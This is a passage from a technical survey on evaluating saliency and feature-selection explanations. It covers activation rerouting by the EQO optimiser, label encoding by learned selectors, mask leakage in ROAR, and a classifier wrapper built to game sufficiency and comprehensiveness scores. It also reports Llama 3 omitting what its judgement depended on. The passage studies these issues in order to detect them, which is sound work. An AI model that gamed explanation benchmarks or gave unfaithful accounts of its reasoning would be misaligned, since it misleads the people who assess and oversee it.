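If a map's restored pixels produce the class through the original channels, removing those channels should lower the score considerably. On 3,000 images, most methods kept roughly 0.36 to 0.46 of their score after the removal, while EQO kept 0.793 on VGG-16 and 0.822 on ResNet-50.

Removing the same number of randomly chosen channels from VGG-16 barely changed any method's score, so the result depends on which channels are missing. In repeats of the check on VGG-16 with three different layers and three stopping points, EQO's ratio was always at least 0.25 higher than any other method's.

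The check can also reveal a difference that the insertion score hardly shows. On 500 bird photos from CUB-200-2011, EQO's insertion score with VGG-16 was only 0.033 higher than the best established method's. EQO's ratio was 0.736, while no other method exceeded 0.540.

Redundant evidence alone does not explain such high ratios. The original photo lost at least half its class probability when the channels were removed, so the remaining channels could not sustain the prediction while responding at their normal strength. EQO's images must have made at least some of these remaining channels respond more strongly.

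However, the ratio does not show that these were new features. EQO maximises the raw class score, which can keep rising after the probability is close to 1. Suppose "dog" has a raw score of 10 on the original photo and the other 999 classes each have 0. The probability of "dog" is then 0.957. Removing channels that contribute 3.2 points lowers it to 0.473. If a masked image makes all the same channels respond twice as strongly, the raw score is 20, and removing those channels lowers it to 13.6. The probability is still 0.999, although the network used the same features in the same proportions. A high ratio can therefore come from exaggerating the original features or from switching to others. Repeating the check with the raw scores held at their original level would help to distinguish these two causes.

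#### Comparing activations

Zhang and McMillan also compare the network's activations on the partly restored images with those on the original. They use the mean squared error, which grows with any difference, and the cosine similarity, which ignores the overall strength of the activations and is 1 when their patterns match perfectly. The results below are for the last feature layer.

| Method | Error, VGG-16 | Similarity, VGG-16 | Error, ResNet-50 | Similarity, ResNet-50 |
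|---|---|---|---|---|
| Grad-CAM | 0.755 | 0.537 | 0.505 | 0.701 |
| Integrated Gradients | 1.173 | 0.260 | 0.817 | 0.485 |
| EQO | 3.619 | 0.344 | 1.494 | 0.592 |

EQO has the largest errors, but Integrated Gradients, an established gradient method, has lower similarity on both networks. Integrated Gradients is unlikely to be rerouting the computation, since its insertion scores are only 0.098 and 0.154. Its partly restored images probably fail to activate the original features. Low similarity is therefore suspicious only when the network keeps its prediction. EQO's very large errors and moderate similarity also suggest that exaggerated responses account for part of its difference from the original.

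#### Explaining a black image

In the remaining check, EQO had to explain a class on an entirely black image. For each ImageNet network, the researchers ran 999 searches, one for every class except the one the network already predicted for the black image. A search succeeded if the final masked image made the requested class the network's top prediction. On convolutional networks, EQO succeeded in 92.8 to 100% of searches.

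It may seem impossible for a mask to turn a black image into anything else. The explanation is that the fill is not black. Before an image enters the network, a standard step subtracts the average colour of the training photos. The researchers fill the removed pixels with zeros after this step, and zero then stands for the average colour, which is grey. Each pixel of the masked image is

α × black + (1 − α) × grey

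The mask can therefore set each pixel to any shade between black and grey, which is enough to draw a picture. If the fill were also black, the formula would give black for every value of α, and the search could never change the prediction.

The test comes from Wagner and colleagues, who also used a grey fill. Without their filter, the search succeeded for all 998 classes they tried on each of four networks. The filter reduced the success rate to at most 0.1%.

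This result shows that the shape of a mask can contain enough evidence for almost any class. This can also happen on a photo, where the mask can create patterns from the difference between the image and the fill. But a photo contains competing evidence, and the insertion test restores pixels completely instead of in finely adjusted shades. The black-image test therefore measures what an optimiser can do under easy conditions, and the channel check gives better evidence of what it did on real photos.

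### ClipGrad

To prevent rerouting, Zhang and McMillan add a rule called ClipGrad to EQO. In its strictest version, value matching, the search may move a unit's activation towards its value on the original image but not away from it. For example, if the original activation was 2, the search can lower a current activation of 2.5 but not raise it, and can raise one of 1.5 but not lower it.

The rule follows from adding a penalty to the loss. Write z₀ for a unit's activation on the original image, z for its activation on the masked image, and g for the gradient of the insertion loss with respect to z. The search moves against the gradient, so a negative g raises the activation. The penalty for each unit is |g| × |z − z₀|, where |g| acts as a fixed weight that makes the match more important for units with more influence on the score. The combined gradient is

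g + |g| × sign(z − z₀)

The two terms are equal in size, so they either cancel or add up to 2g. They cancel exactly when the change would move z further from z₀. The factor of 2 only affects the step size, so the rule amounts to either keeping a gradient or setting it to zero, with no strength setting to tune for each layer.

When a unit is outside its bounds, FGVis discards every gradient for it, while ClipGrad keeps those that would bring the unit back within bounds.

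Three looser versions block fewer changes. Inactivated binary matching only stops the search from raising units that were inactive on the original image. Inactivated value matching stops the search from raising any unit above its original value, and activated value matching stops it from lowering any unit below its original value. The table shows the effect of each version.

| Method | Insertion, VGG-16 | Deletion, VGG-16 | Channel ratio, VGG-16 | Insertion, ResNet-50 | Deletion, ResNet-50 | Channel ratio, ResNet-50 |
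|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| EQO without ClipGrad | 0.729 | 0.185 | 0.793 | 0.849 | 0.207 | 0.822 |
| Value matching | 0.512 | 0.117 | 0.360 | 0.590 | 0.121 | 0.422 |
| Inactivated binary matching | 0.566 | 0.081 | 0.423 | 0.626 | 0.093 | 0.458 |
| Inactivated value matching | 0.489 | 0.130 | 0.365 | 0.561 | 0.135 | 0.417 |
| Activated value matching | 0.557 | 0.080 | 0.424 | 0.601 | 0.113 | 0.413 |
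| Grad-CAM | 0.453 | 0.102 | 0.388 | 0.563 | 0.139 | 0.433 |

Value matching lowers EQO's insertion score by about 30% on both networks, so most of EQO's lead over Grad-CAM disappears when the original activations constrain the search. The deletion scores improve with every version of ClipGrad. Because the search never optimises these scores, their improvement supports the claim that the constrained maps are better.

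ClipGrad is designed to keep activations close to their original values, so a good match in the activation comparison shows only that the rule works. The channel ratio is a more independent test, since ClipGrad does not use information about which channels supported the original prediction.

The constrained maps are also less scattered. A map counted as fragmented if its largest connected patch held less than a quarter of the map's top 20% of pixels. All 100 maps from plain EQO were fragmented, compared with none of the 300 from value matching and 23 of the 300 from inactivated binary matching.

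Value matching helps most in the early layers. Applying it only to the first 16 layers of VGG-16 gave an insertion score of 0.525 and an activation error of 0.559, close to the 0.512 and 0.545 for the full set of layers. Applying it only to layers 16 to 30 gave 0.430 and 0.717, and the maps were diffuse. Small changes in the early detectors seem to grow as they pass through the network, and correcting them later is less effective.

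Value matching lowered EQO's insertion score more on the newer ConvNeXt-Tiny, from 0.791 to 0.513, which is below both Grad-CAM at 0.588 and RISE at 0.541. The channel ratio fell from 0.865 to 0.492. Inactivated binary matching scored 0.606 on insertion with a ratio of 0.573, both slightly higher than Grad-CAM's.

### When the checks disagree

Activated value matching passes the channel check but fails the black-image test on some networks. On VGG-16, its channel ratio of 0.424 is close to those of established methods, but on a black image it produced the requested class in 95.2% of cases. On AlexNet, another older network, it did so in 93.8%.

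This version stops the search from silencing the original units but lets it activate new ones. On a photo, the original units stay in use, so removing their channels lowers the score. A black image probably activates few useful features, so the rule would preserve little and the search could still add new ones.

The failure depends on the network's design. Activated value matching induced the requested class in only 0.1% of cases on ResNet-50 and never on GoogLeNet, but in 20.7% on ConvNeXt-Tiny. On ConvNeXt-Tiny it also matched the original activations more closely than any other method, so a close match on photos doesn't guarantee that a method won't draw patterns on a blank canvas. Value matching was the most reliable version on this test, inducing the requested class in at most 0.1% of cases on each of the five convolutional networks.

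The channel check has no exact equivalent for vision transformers, which represent an image as tokens, one for each patch. For DeiT-Small, Zhang and McMillan removed tokens instead of channels, choosing those that mattered most to the original prediction. The results on 500 images were much less clear.

| Method | Ratio after token removal |
|---|---|
| Transformer Explainability | 0.364 |
| LeGrad | 0.370 |
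| Extremal perturbations | 0.387 |
| EQO with value matching | 0.397 |
| EQO without ClipGrad | 0.453 |
| SLOC | 0.462 |
| AttnLRP | 0.467 |

Two existing methods, SLOC and AttnLRP, have higher ratios than plain EQO, so the check does not single out the optimiser that is supposed to be rerouting the prediction. Value matching lowers EQO's ratio by 0.056 (95% confidence interval 0.030 to 0.083), so ClipGrad has some effect.

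One reason may be that tokens and channels divide the network's information differently. A channel represents one feature at every position, while a token represents many features at one position. Removing tokens tests whether a map depends on the same places as the original prediction, so a map could pass this test by using the wrong features in the right part of the image.

Zhang and McMillan acknowledge that the token check separates methods less well, and base their case for transformers mainly on the black-image test and on the outputs of the last attention layer. On those outputs, EQO had an error of 0.260, while the errors of the five existing methods ranged from 0.175 to 0.193. Value matching had the lowest error, 0.116, but it directly constrains the outputs being compared.

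### How far the argument reaches

All three checks assume that a faithful explanation should preserve the network's original computation. This is reasonable if the goal is to learn how the network reached a particular prediction, but it is a demanding standard for an image with most of its pixels missing. If a map correctly marks the dog and the background is hidden, the background detectors will stop activating. The activation comparison counts this as a difference even if the background never affected the prediction. A network may also need to rely more on a dog's ears when the dog's body is hidden. This changes the computation, but it could show how the network handles partial evidence.

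ClipGrad also makes maps harder to judge by eye, because it gives the search information about the whole photo, including parts that had little influence on the class. In an earlier version of the paper, Zhang and McMillan started from random noise and optimised the image for the class score while applying ClipGrad with the original photo's activations. Most versions of the rule recovered the photo surprisingly well, and value matching did best. Zhang and McMillan took this as evidence that ClipGrad preserves the internal representation. But it also means that a constrained map may outline the dog partly because ClipGrad favours anything that resembles the original photo, so a clean outline is not good evidence that the network relied on everything inside it.

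The channel ratio has no threshold for failure either. On convolutional networks, EQO's ratio is far enough from those of other methods that none is needed, but a new method with a ratio of 0.6 would be hard to classify. The ratio also depends on how many channels the evaluator removes. On the last feature layer of VGG-16, Grad-CAM's ratio is 0.246 if channels are removed until the class probability falls to a quarter of its original value, 0.390 at half, and 0.522 at three quarters. A method's ratio is therefore meaningful only when compared with those of other methods under the same settings.

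A larger gap is that the researchers did not test fills that replace the missing parts with realistic content, which would give a mask less opportunity to create strange edges and textures. In a separate experiment on 500 images with VGG-16, they created and scored maps with two other fills. With grey, plain EQO had an insertion score of 0.682, against 0.487 with value matching. With a blurred copy of the photo, the scores were 0.888 and 0.628, so EQO's advantage is not limited to plain colours. However, neither fill produces the kind of image the network saw in training.

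This experiment also doesn't show what happens when the fill changes after the search, but the earlier version of the paper offers a hint. It searched for maps using random plain colours as the fill, then scored them with a blurred fill. Optimisation without ClipGrad scored only 0.511 on VGG-16, below Grad-CAM at 0.624 and inactivated binary matching at 0.656. If the mismatch caused this result, the unconstrained maps contained patterns that worked only with the fill used in the search. The method also changed between the two versions, so differences between their results can't be attributed to the fill alone. Any optimiser could still be tested by scoring its maps with a fill that the search never used, which would take little computation and need no access to the network's internal activity.

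The results give little reason to distrust the insertion scores of established methods. Grad-CAM, RISE and the others all had low channel ratios on convolutional networks, so their scores depended heavily on the features behind the original prediction. Optimisation alone does not cause the problem. Extremal perturbations are also optimised for a high class score, but their ratios were 0.368 on VGG-16 and 0.408 on ResNet-50. Unlike EQO's masks, theirs have to be smooth. Their insertion scores were close to Grad-CAM's, which suggests that much of EQO's extra score came from the freedom to create fine patterns.

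The optimisers that rank whole regions, such as LiMA and AHA, have less freedom to draw patterns than EQO, but more than a method that doesn't use the score. Zhang and McMillan did not include them in their comparison, so their high insertion scores still need this check. A ratio near Grad-CAM's would make those scores more convincing, while one near EQO's would suggest that even coarse regions give an optimiser enough freedom to change how the network reaches its answer.

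## Selections that give away the predicted label

The optimisers in the last two sections searched for high-scoring maps of a fixed model. A learned selector can get a high score more easily because it trains together with the classifier that takes its selections as input. The selector can learn to encode the predicted label in its choice of features, and the classifier can learn to decode it.

Jennifer Hsia and colleagues give a simple example in *Goodhart's Law Applies to NLP's Explanation Benchmarks*. A selector reads a whole film review and passes only one piece of it to a classifier, which has to predict whether the review is positive. The selector could pass a full stop whenever the review is positive and a comma whenever it is negative. The classifier would learn this code during training and use the punctuation mark to predict the label.

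This is called encoding, where the choice of what to keep reveals the label regardless of what the kept part contains. The selector made its decision using the whole review, and the full stop contains none of the reasons for that decision, even though it is the shortest possible explanation and the only text the classifier used.

### How selectors learn to encode

Jethani, Sudarshan and colleagues (2021), in *Have We Learned to Explain?*, studied two methods that train a selector and a classifier together, L2X and INVASE. L2X fixes the number of features (pixels or words) in advance, while INVASE charges a penalty λ for each one. With the penalty, the reward for one training example is

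reward = log p(correct label | selected features) − λ × number of selected features

A selector earns the same reward for a feature that only signals the label as for one that contains evidence, and signaling takes fewer features because one is enough. Jethani and colleagues prove that if the input fully determines the label, and there are at least as many features as classes, the best selector keeps at most one feature per input.

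Each image in MNIST, a collection of handwritten digits, has 784 pixels, and there are only ten digits, so the position of a single selected pixel could encode both the digit and one of 78 levels of confidence. When L2X could keep only one pixel, its classifier still named the right digit in 96.0% of test images, compared with 97.8% for an ordinary classifier that saw whole images.

Joint training can also hide a feature that determines which other features matter, which Jethani and colleagues call a control flow feature. Their example is predicting whether patients with chest pain will die. If a blood test for troponin shows heart injury, the doctor should look at images of the heart. If the test is normal, a chest X-ray may be more informative. A selector can read the troponin value and show only the relevant image, and the classifier can then infer the test result from which image it received.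 The explanation omits troponin, although it affected every prediction.

### REAL-X and EVAL-X

To prevent the selector from encoding the label in its choice of features, Jethani and colleagues train the classifier on random selections. Each feature has a 50% chance of staying visible, regardless of the image, so the pattern of visible features carries no information about the label and the classifier can learn only from the features' values. REAL-X is a selector trained using such a classifier. EVAL-X is a separate classifier, trained in the same way, that evaluates a method by predicting the label from the features the method selected.

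This resembles the masked training that Hase and colleagues proposed, except that EVAL-X is a second model used alongside the original. It estimates how well the selected features predict the label in the data.

The table shows the results on MNIST. BASE-X is a control that uses REAL-X's optimisation procedure and penalty but trains the selector and classifier jointly.

| Method | Accuracy of its own classifier (%) | Accuracy of EVAL-X (%) |
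|---|---|---|
| L2X | 96.0 | 11.4 |
| INVASE | 93.1 | 50.3 |
| BASE-X | 92.8 | 56.9 |
| REAL-X | 93.8 | 86.7 |

EVAL-X did little better than chance when given the single pixels L2X selected, so nearly all of L2X's accuracy came from encoding the predicted label in its choice of pixel. BASE-X selected only a few pixels or none in some images of the digits 1 and 7, and even an empty selection can signal the label.

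INVASE's result is harder to interpret. Jethani and colleagues report that INVASE selected much the same pixels for every digit. If the pixels had been exactly the same, the selection could not have revealed the label, and a good evaluator model should have come close to the 93.1% of INVASE's own classifier. Either small differences between the selections still encoded the label, or EVAL-X underestimated how informative the pixels were. The second explanation is possible because the random masks used to train EVAL-X keep about 392 of the 784 pixels and almost never fewer than 350, so a small selection is an out-of-distribution input for it.

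The researchers also used 5,600 chest X-rays, about half of which showed an enlarged heart. Under EVAL-X, L2X's accuracy fell from 75.0% to 54.0% and BASE-X's fell from 74.3% to 51.7%, close to guessing. Two radiologists then ranked the four methods on 50 X-rays by whether the selected regions were enough for a diagnosis. REAL-X did best with an average rank of 1.08, followed by BASE-X at 2.29. This suggests that REAL-X's selections are plausible, but the radiologists could not tell which regions a classifier had used.

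EVAL-X gave mixed results on three artificial datasets in which the sign of one feature, the switch, decided which of the other features determined the label. REAL-X selected the switch every time, while the jointly trained methods selected it in 24.3 to 61.5% of cases. But EVAL-X's scores barely reflected this difference. On one dataset, L2X selected the switch only 24.3% of the time, yet EVAL-X was 68.4% accurate on L2X's selections, compared with 68.6% on REAL-X's.

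### Two attacks on EVAL-X

Hsia and colleagues set out to encode labels without EVAL-X noticing. They used film reviews and a BERT classifier with an accuracy of 92.5%. Their simpler attack needs only the classifier's predicted label:

1. Count how often each word appears in positive and in negative training reviews.
2. Ask the classifier for its prediction on a new review.
3. Keep the words in that review with the highest likelihood ratio, meaning their frequency under the predicted label divided by their frequency under the other label.

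The selection uses no information about the classifier except its predicted label. Two classifiers that predict the same label for a review therefore get the same explanation, even if their internal workings are completely different.

The other attack uses the evaluator, EVAL-X, to choose the words. An attacker with EVAL-X's weights can test each word of the review and keep one that makes EVAL-X predict the desired label, which reproduces the classifier's accuracy exactly. Without the weights, the attacker can train copies, because the training recipe is public and EVAL-X is trained on the classifier's own training set. Hsia and colleagues trained four copies and combined them by majority vote. The table shows how accurately the real EVAL-X predicted the label from the selected words.

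| Words kept | Likelihood ratio (%) | Copies of EVAL-X (%) |
|---|---|---|
| 1 | 61.5 | 84.0 |
| 10 | 83.7 | 80.0 |
| 50 | 91.7 | 83.0 |
| 100 | 92.4 | 91.0 |

Whether these attacks succeed depends on how large a fall in accuracy counts as detection. Jethani and colleagues specified only a sharp decline, so Hsia and colleagues set the threshold at 10%. They treat an accuracy of 83.0% as escaping detection, so they evidently mean ten percentage points, which puts the threshold at 82.5%. By this standard, likelihood ratios escape detection with ten words but not with one or five. The ten-word result is close to the threshold, and it varied by about 5.4 points between evaluators trained from different random starts.

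The 10% threshold works well on the digits, where REAL-X lost 7.1 points and every other method lost at least 35.9. REAL-X would also have failed under a much stricter threshold. The 10% threshold works less well on the artificial data. On the dataset above, INVASE lost only 4.5 points, although it left out the switch in more than half of the cases.

The copies did well less consistently. Hsia and colleagues report that the copies pass at 50 words or more, but the paper's figures show that a single word also passes. With one copy instead of four, the results varied by 10 to 13 points between evaluators.

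Words such as "superb", unlike a full stop, really are evidence of a positive review, which explains why longer selections score so well. But EVAL-X measures whether the words fit the label, while faithfulness concerns whether the classifier used them. Suppose a classifier calls a review positive because of the director's name. Selecting words by likelihood ratio would still pick out "superb", and that selection would score well on EVAL-X.

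### A formal definition of encoding

The full stop is an obvious case, but "superb" is not, and the argument over EVAL-X needs a criterion for deciding such cases. Puli, Nguyen and Ranganath (2024), in *Explanations that reveal all through the definition of encoding*, supply one. Write y for the label, v for a set of selected positions, a for the values at those positions, and E for whether the selector chose v for this input. The selector is encoding if, for selections that occur with more than zero probability,

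P(y | values at v are a, E = 1) ≠ P(y | values at v are a)

The selector's choice of these features carries information about the label that their values do not. Nearly every review contains a full stop, so finding one doesn't help predict the label, but knowing that the selector chose it is enough to determine the label.

A selector can use hidden information without encoding the label, as long as that information is irrelevant to the label. For example, if it flips a coin to decide which of two words to show, its choice reveals only the result of the flip. A selector that always keeps the same positions isn't encoding the label either, even if those positions are uninformative.

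One of the paper's examples has three features, a, b and c, each 0 or 1 with equal probability. If c is 1, the label equals a in 90% of cases. If c is 0, the label equals b in 90% of cases. A selector shows a when c is 1 and b when c is 0, but never shows c. Suppose it shows a, and a is 1. Given only that a is 1, the probability that the label is 1 is 0.7, because a might be the irrelevant feature. But someone who knows how the selector works can infer that c is 1, which raises the probability to 0.9. The selector is therefore encoding, like the one that hid the troponin value.

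Encoding can also occur with words that look like good evidence. A selector might classify "My day was terrible, but the movie was not great" as a negative review and then select "terrible" because that word is generally the stronger sign of a negative review, even though here it describes the day. The likelihood ratio attack similarly picks words typical of the label, regardless of what they refer to. If a review contains both "superb" and "dull", the choice between them reveals the classifier's prediction, so the attack is also encoding by this definition.

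### Which metrics detect encoding

Puli and colleagues call a metric a weak detector if no encoding selection can reach the highest possible score, and a strong detector if every encoding selection scores below every non-encoding one.

They prove that EVAL-X is a weak detector but not a strong one. The three-feature example shows why. They score EVAL-X by the average logarithm of the probability it gives to the correct label, so higher is better and 0 is perfect. The encoding selector scores

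0.9 × log 0.7 + 0.1 × log 0.3 = −0.44

Showing a or b together with c involves no encoding and would score −0.33, so the encoding selector does not reach the maximum score. Always showing c alone also involves no encoding, but it scores log 0.5 = −0.69 because c alone provides no information about the label. If only one feature can be shown, the encoding selector gets the best available score.

The proof of weak detection assumes an evaluator that outputs the true probabilities. A trained evaluator makes mistakes, so the proof doesn't contradict the result of Hsia and colleagues, whose attack with EVAL-X's weights matched the classifier's accuracy using a single word. Puli and colleagues give an example in which an evaluator wrongly predicts 1 with certainty when given only a particular noise feature, and 0 when given only another. A selector that shows the matching noise feature for each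 label gets a perfect score. Searching for words that produce the desired output from EVAL-X can find mistakes like these.

To get a strong detector, Puli and colleagues subtract a penalty from the EVAL-X score and call the result STRIPE-X:

STRIPE-X = EVAL-X − α × extra information

The extra information is how much the selector's choice reveals about the label beyond the selected values. It is zero only when there is no encoding. To estimate it, the researchers train another classifier to predict the selector's choice from the selected values, with and without the label. If the label improves this prediction, the choice depends on the label.

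In the three-feature example, the extra information is about 0.10. The researchers set α to 20 in all their experiments. With that value, the encoding selector would score −0.44 − 2.04 = −2.48, well below the −0.69 for always showing c.

The images used to test the metrics were made of four patches, with a cat or a dog in each of the two right patches. The colour of the left side determined whether the top or bottom animal was the label. The score for ROAR, the remove-and-retrain test, is the prediction loss of the new model trained after the removal. Higher scores are better in every column.

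| Selection | Encoding? | ROAR | EVAL-X | STRIPE-X |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Colour and the deciding animal | No | 0.69 | −0.34 | −0.38 |
| Always the bottom right patch | No | 0.59 | −0.61 | −0.61 |
| A patch whose position gives the label | Yes | 0.51 | −0.69 | −5.95 |
| The patch most typical of the label | Yes | 0.69 | −0.41 | −1.30 |
| The deciding animal without the colour | Yes | 0.69 | −0.41 | −0.87 |

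ROAR gave two of the encoding selections the same score as the best selection because the colour alone does not predict the label. Once the deciding animal is removed, the new model predicts no better than chance, so the score does not reflect that these selections left out the colour.

STRIPE-X scored all three encoding selections below −0.69, the score of a constant 50% guess. A non-encoding selection cannot score below that if the estimates are accurate. STRIPE-X also detected encoding in REAL-X's selections. When REAL-X could select only one patch, it chose the deciding animal without the colour on every image. This does not conflict with its perfect record on the switch in the 2021 experiments, where it could select any number of features, with a penalty for each. REAL-X trains against the same kind of classifier as EVAL-X, and when it can select only one feature, an encoding selection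 gets the highest score.

Language models can also encode the predicted label in the words they select. Puli and colleagues asked Llama 3 to judge reviews such as "My day was resplendent and the movie was hollow" and to list every word its judgement depended on. Each review ended either with "that is it" or with an instruction to reverse the adjectives. For more than 70% of the reviews, Llama 3 listed the adjective that described the film but not the ending that determined which adjective it was. Its STRIPE-X score was −2.78. The experiment shows that the problem can occur in written explanations, but it does not establish how common the problem is today, because the reviews are artificial and the model dates from 2024.

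A drawback of strong detection is that it must rank every selection without encoding, even a useless one, above every selection with encoding. In the table, always showing the bottom right patch scores higher than showing the deciding animal without the colour, although the fixed patch is irrelevant whenever the colour points to the top. A user who wants to know which animal mattered would do better with the encoding selection, provided they knew what it left out. The penalty also magnifies errors in the estimate, so the best selection lost 0.04 when it should have lost nothing.

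Finally, all these scores describe whatever produced the labels. Puli and colleagues point out that to explain a model, an evaluator should use the model's predictions instead of the true labels. Even then, a good score shows that the selected features predict the model's output, but not that the model used them.

### Class information in the shape of a mask

ROAR can also leak the label through the removed area. In *A Benchmark for Interpretability Methods in Deep Neural Networks*, Hooker, Erhan and colleagues (2019) ran this test on several large image collections. Many popular methods did no better than a random ranking. Only VarGrad and SmoothGrad-Squared, which combine maps from many noisy copies of an image, did better.

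A saliency map can get a bad ROAR score because it missed the important pixels or because it found them. When ROAR removes the pixels that an accurate map ranks as most important, the cow-shaped patch left behind keeps the new model's accuracy high, which lowers the map's score. With a learned selector, the same kind of leak makes a bad explanation look good, because the selection itself encodes the label.

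Rong, Leemann and colleagues (2022), in *A Consistent and Efficient Evaluation Strategy for Attribution Methods*, separate the two sources of information. Write C for the class, M for the mask (the set of removed positions), and X for the image after removal and filling. I(X; C) is the mutual information between X and C, meaning how much knowing one reduces uncertainty about the other. A bar means "given that we already know". Then

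I(X; C) = I(C; X | M) + I(C; M) − I(C; M | X)

The left side determines how accurate the new model can be. The first term on the right is the class information in the remaining pixels, which is what the evaluator wants to measure. The second is the class information in the mask's shape. The third is the part of the shape's information that is missing from the filled image, and it cancels some or all of the second.

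Suppose the task is to tell whether an object is on the left or the right of a plain background, which takes one bit of information. A perfect map marks the object, and the evaluator removes the object. The remaining pixels are all background, so the first term is 0. The mask covers the object's position, so the second term is 1 bit. If the fill is a distinctive grey, the mask is visible in the image, so the third term is 0. The total is 0 + 1 − 0 = 1 bit, and the new model can be right every time even though the object is gone. If the fill matches the background perfectly, the mask can't be detected in the image, so the third term is 1 bit. The total is then 0, and the map correctly gets a good score.

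Masks from real attribution methods can reveal a lot about an image's class. Rong and colleagues trained a network to classify CIFAR-10 images from the masks alone. With masks from one version of Integrated Gradients, its accuracy reached almost 80%, compared with 85% for a network given the full images. Another network, trained to detect which pixels were filled in, made almost no mistakes when the fill was a constant colour.

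### ROAD and the change in rankings

Rong and colleagues hide the mask by replacing the constant colour with noisy linear imputation, which treats each missing pixel as a weighted average of its eight neighbours. The four direct neighbours each have a weight of 1/6, and the four diagonal ones 1/12. Where missing pixels touch, their values depend on one another, so the method solves for all of them together. It then adds a little random noise, because a network could otherwise learn to recognise pixels that are exact averages. The network that detects filled pixels did much worse on images filled this way.

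The repair changed which method ranked first. The table ranks plain Integrated Gradients (IG) and three variants from best to worst after retraining. SmoothGrad averages the saliency maps of noisy copies of the input, SmoothGrad-Squared averages the squared maps, and VarGrad takes the variance of the maps.

| Pixels removed first | Constant fill | Noisy linear imputation |
|---|---|---|
| Most important | IG, VarGrad, SmoothGrad-Squared, SmoothGrad | SmoothGrad, IG, SmoothGrad-Squared, VarGrad |
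| Least important | SmoothGrad, IG, SmoothGrad-Squared, VarGrad | SmoothGrad, IG, SmoothGrad-Squared, VarGrad |

With a constant fill, SmoothGrad was worst when the most important pixels were removed first and best when the least important were removed first. The leak would explain this, since SmoothGrad's masks revealed the class with almost 80% accuracy. A mask that reveals the class keeps the new model accurate in both orders. High accuracy counts against a map in the first order but in its favour in the second.

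Across all eight methods, the rank correlation between the two orders rose from −0.01 to 0.61. (A correlation of 1 means identical rankings, and 0 means no relation.) With the new fill, retraining also barely changed the rankings. The correlation between rankings with and without retraining rose from 0.15 to 0.84 when the most important pixels went first, and from 0.09 to 0.94 when the least important went first. Rong and colleagues therefore drop the retraining and call the result ROAD, for remove and debias. Evaluating one method took 33 seconds with ROAD, compared with 3,903 with ROAR.

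The leak may have caused much of the earlier disagreement. However, the two orders also agreed more without retraining, where their correlation rose from 0.01 to 0.58. A model that never trained on masked images cannot have learned to predict the label from the masks' shapes, so this improvement probably came from more natural-looking images. The new fill reduces both the leak and the unnatural look of masked images, and the experiment cannot fully separate the two effects. Agreement between two tests also does not prove that either is right.

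ROAD still depends on the shape of the mask. *On Pitfalls of RemOve-And-Retrain* (2023) blurred finished maps, or replaced each value with the highest one nearby, and then ran ROAD again. In most comparisons the average accuracy after removal fell, which counts as an improvement. The paper argues that this processing doesn't use the model and so can't add information about it, which means the better score must come from the geometry of the mask. That doesn't quite follow, because averaging neighbouring values can also remove noise, and a less noisy map may rank the regions more accurately without any new information. But anyone can blur a map, so a method's lead on ROAD means little unless the maps from competing methods were processed the same way.

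### Redundant evidence and retraining

Gevaert and colleagues object that a retrained network can rely on evidence the original ignored, and even a perfect fill would not answer that objection. *Do Input Gradients Highlight Discriminative Features?* (2021), which builds on ROAR, defends retraining by arguing that networks with similar designs tend to learn similar classifiers. This is more plausible when the networks train on the same images than when one trains on images missing the evidence the other used.

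Suppose every photo of a dog also shows a lead, and the original model uses only the dog. A correct map marks the dog. When the evaluator removes the dog from all the images and trains a new model on them, that model learns to recognise the lead, and its accuracy barely falls. ROAR therefore gives a perfectly faithful map about the same score as a random one. An ordinary deletion test would not have this problem, because the original model never learned to use the lead. Redundant features that the original model uses already distort deletion scores, but with retraining, redundant features that it ignored can distort the scores too.

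Images often keep much of their predictive information after most pixels are removed. In an earlier version of the ROAR study, *Evaluating Feature Importance Estimates* (2018), a retrained network still reached 63.53% accuracy with 90% of the inputs removed, against 76.68% on the original images. Most of the accuracy range over which saliency maps could differ therefore lies in the last tenth of the pixels.

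*Geometrically Guided Integrated Gradients* (Rahman, Lewis and Plis, 2022) describes this weakness and points to an alternative, retain-and-retrain, which keeps only the top-ranked features and trains a new model on them. The new model can't use a spare lead that the map ranked low, because that lead is removed with the other low-ranked features. But this brings back the problem of the full stop and the comma, because a model trained only on the selected parts can learn any code in the selection. L2X's single pixels contain almost no evidence about the digit, yet they would probably score about as well as they did with L2X's own classifier.

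## Changing the model instead of the explanation

The owner of a text classifier can raise its sufficiency and comprehensiveness scores by changing only how it responds to shortened texts. Hsia and colleagues did this in the first experiment of *Goodhart's Law Applies to NLP's Explanation Benchmarks*, before attacking EVAL-X.

### A wrapper that recognises shortened texts

The shortened texts that an evaluator uses for the two scores are easy to recognise. *Learning from Sufficient Rationales* (2025) notes that they are often incomplete and ungrammatical, which makes models behave irregularly.

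Hsia and colleagues trained a BERT network, the detector, to tell full texts from shortened ones. It must also identify which label the explanation was for, because the scores use the confidence in that label. With two labels, it must distinguish five cases: the full text, the words selected for each label, and the words left after removing each selection. Each combination of classifier and saliency method needs its own detector, trained on the full and shortened forms of every training text.

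A wrapper around the original classifier then responds according to the detected case:

- For a full text, it returns the original classifier's output.
- For the selected words alone, it returns a confidence of 1 in the label they were selected for.
- For the text without those words, it returns a confidence of 0 in that label.

In the paper's example, a classifier is 0.7 confident that "I like this movie. The acting is great." is positive. The explanation selects "like", "acting", "is" and "great". The classifier's confidence is 0.4 on the remaining words, "I this movie. The", so comprehensiveness is 0.7 − 0.4 = 0.3. The wrapper detects that the selected words have been removed from a positive review and returns 0, which raises comprehensiveness to 0.7. On the selected words alone, it returns 1 instead of the original 0.8, so sufficiency rises from 0.1 to 0.3. The wrapper does not change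 the prediction for the full review, the confidence of 0.7 or the selected words.

### Why the sum cannot exceed 1

Write c for p(x), the confidence on the full text, and r again for the selected words. Comprehensiveness is at most c, which it reaches when the confidence on the remaining words is 0. Sufficiency is at most 1 − c, which it reaches when the confidence on the selected words is 1. Adding the two definitions gives

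sufficiency + comprehensiveness = [p(r) − c] + [c − p(x without r)] = p(r) − p(x without r)

Both remaining terms are probabilities, so their difference cannot exceed 1. In the example, the wrapper raises the sum from 0.4 to the maximum of 1.

The classifier's confidence on the full text, c, cancels out when we add comprehensiveness and sufficiency. Once we know the predicted label, the sum depends only on the classifier's responses to the two shortened texts, and the wrapper controls both. The value of c affects only how the sum divides between the two scores. For example, a classifier that is 0.99 confident on the full text can reach a comprehensiveness of 0.99 but a sufficiency of only 0.01.

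Scoring predictions instead of confidence would not prevent the attack. *Enhancing Understanding of Language Models with Varied Explanations* defines comprehensiveness by whether the prediction changes when the top words are removed, and sufficiency by whether it stays the same when only those words remain. Nothing cancels in this version, so a perfect wrapper could get the best score on both at once.

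### Results on the ERASER datasets

Hsia and colleagues tested the wrapper on five ERASER datasets, with the top 10% of words as the explanation. The table shows the results for Movies (film reviews) and BoolQ (yes-or-no questions about a passage).

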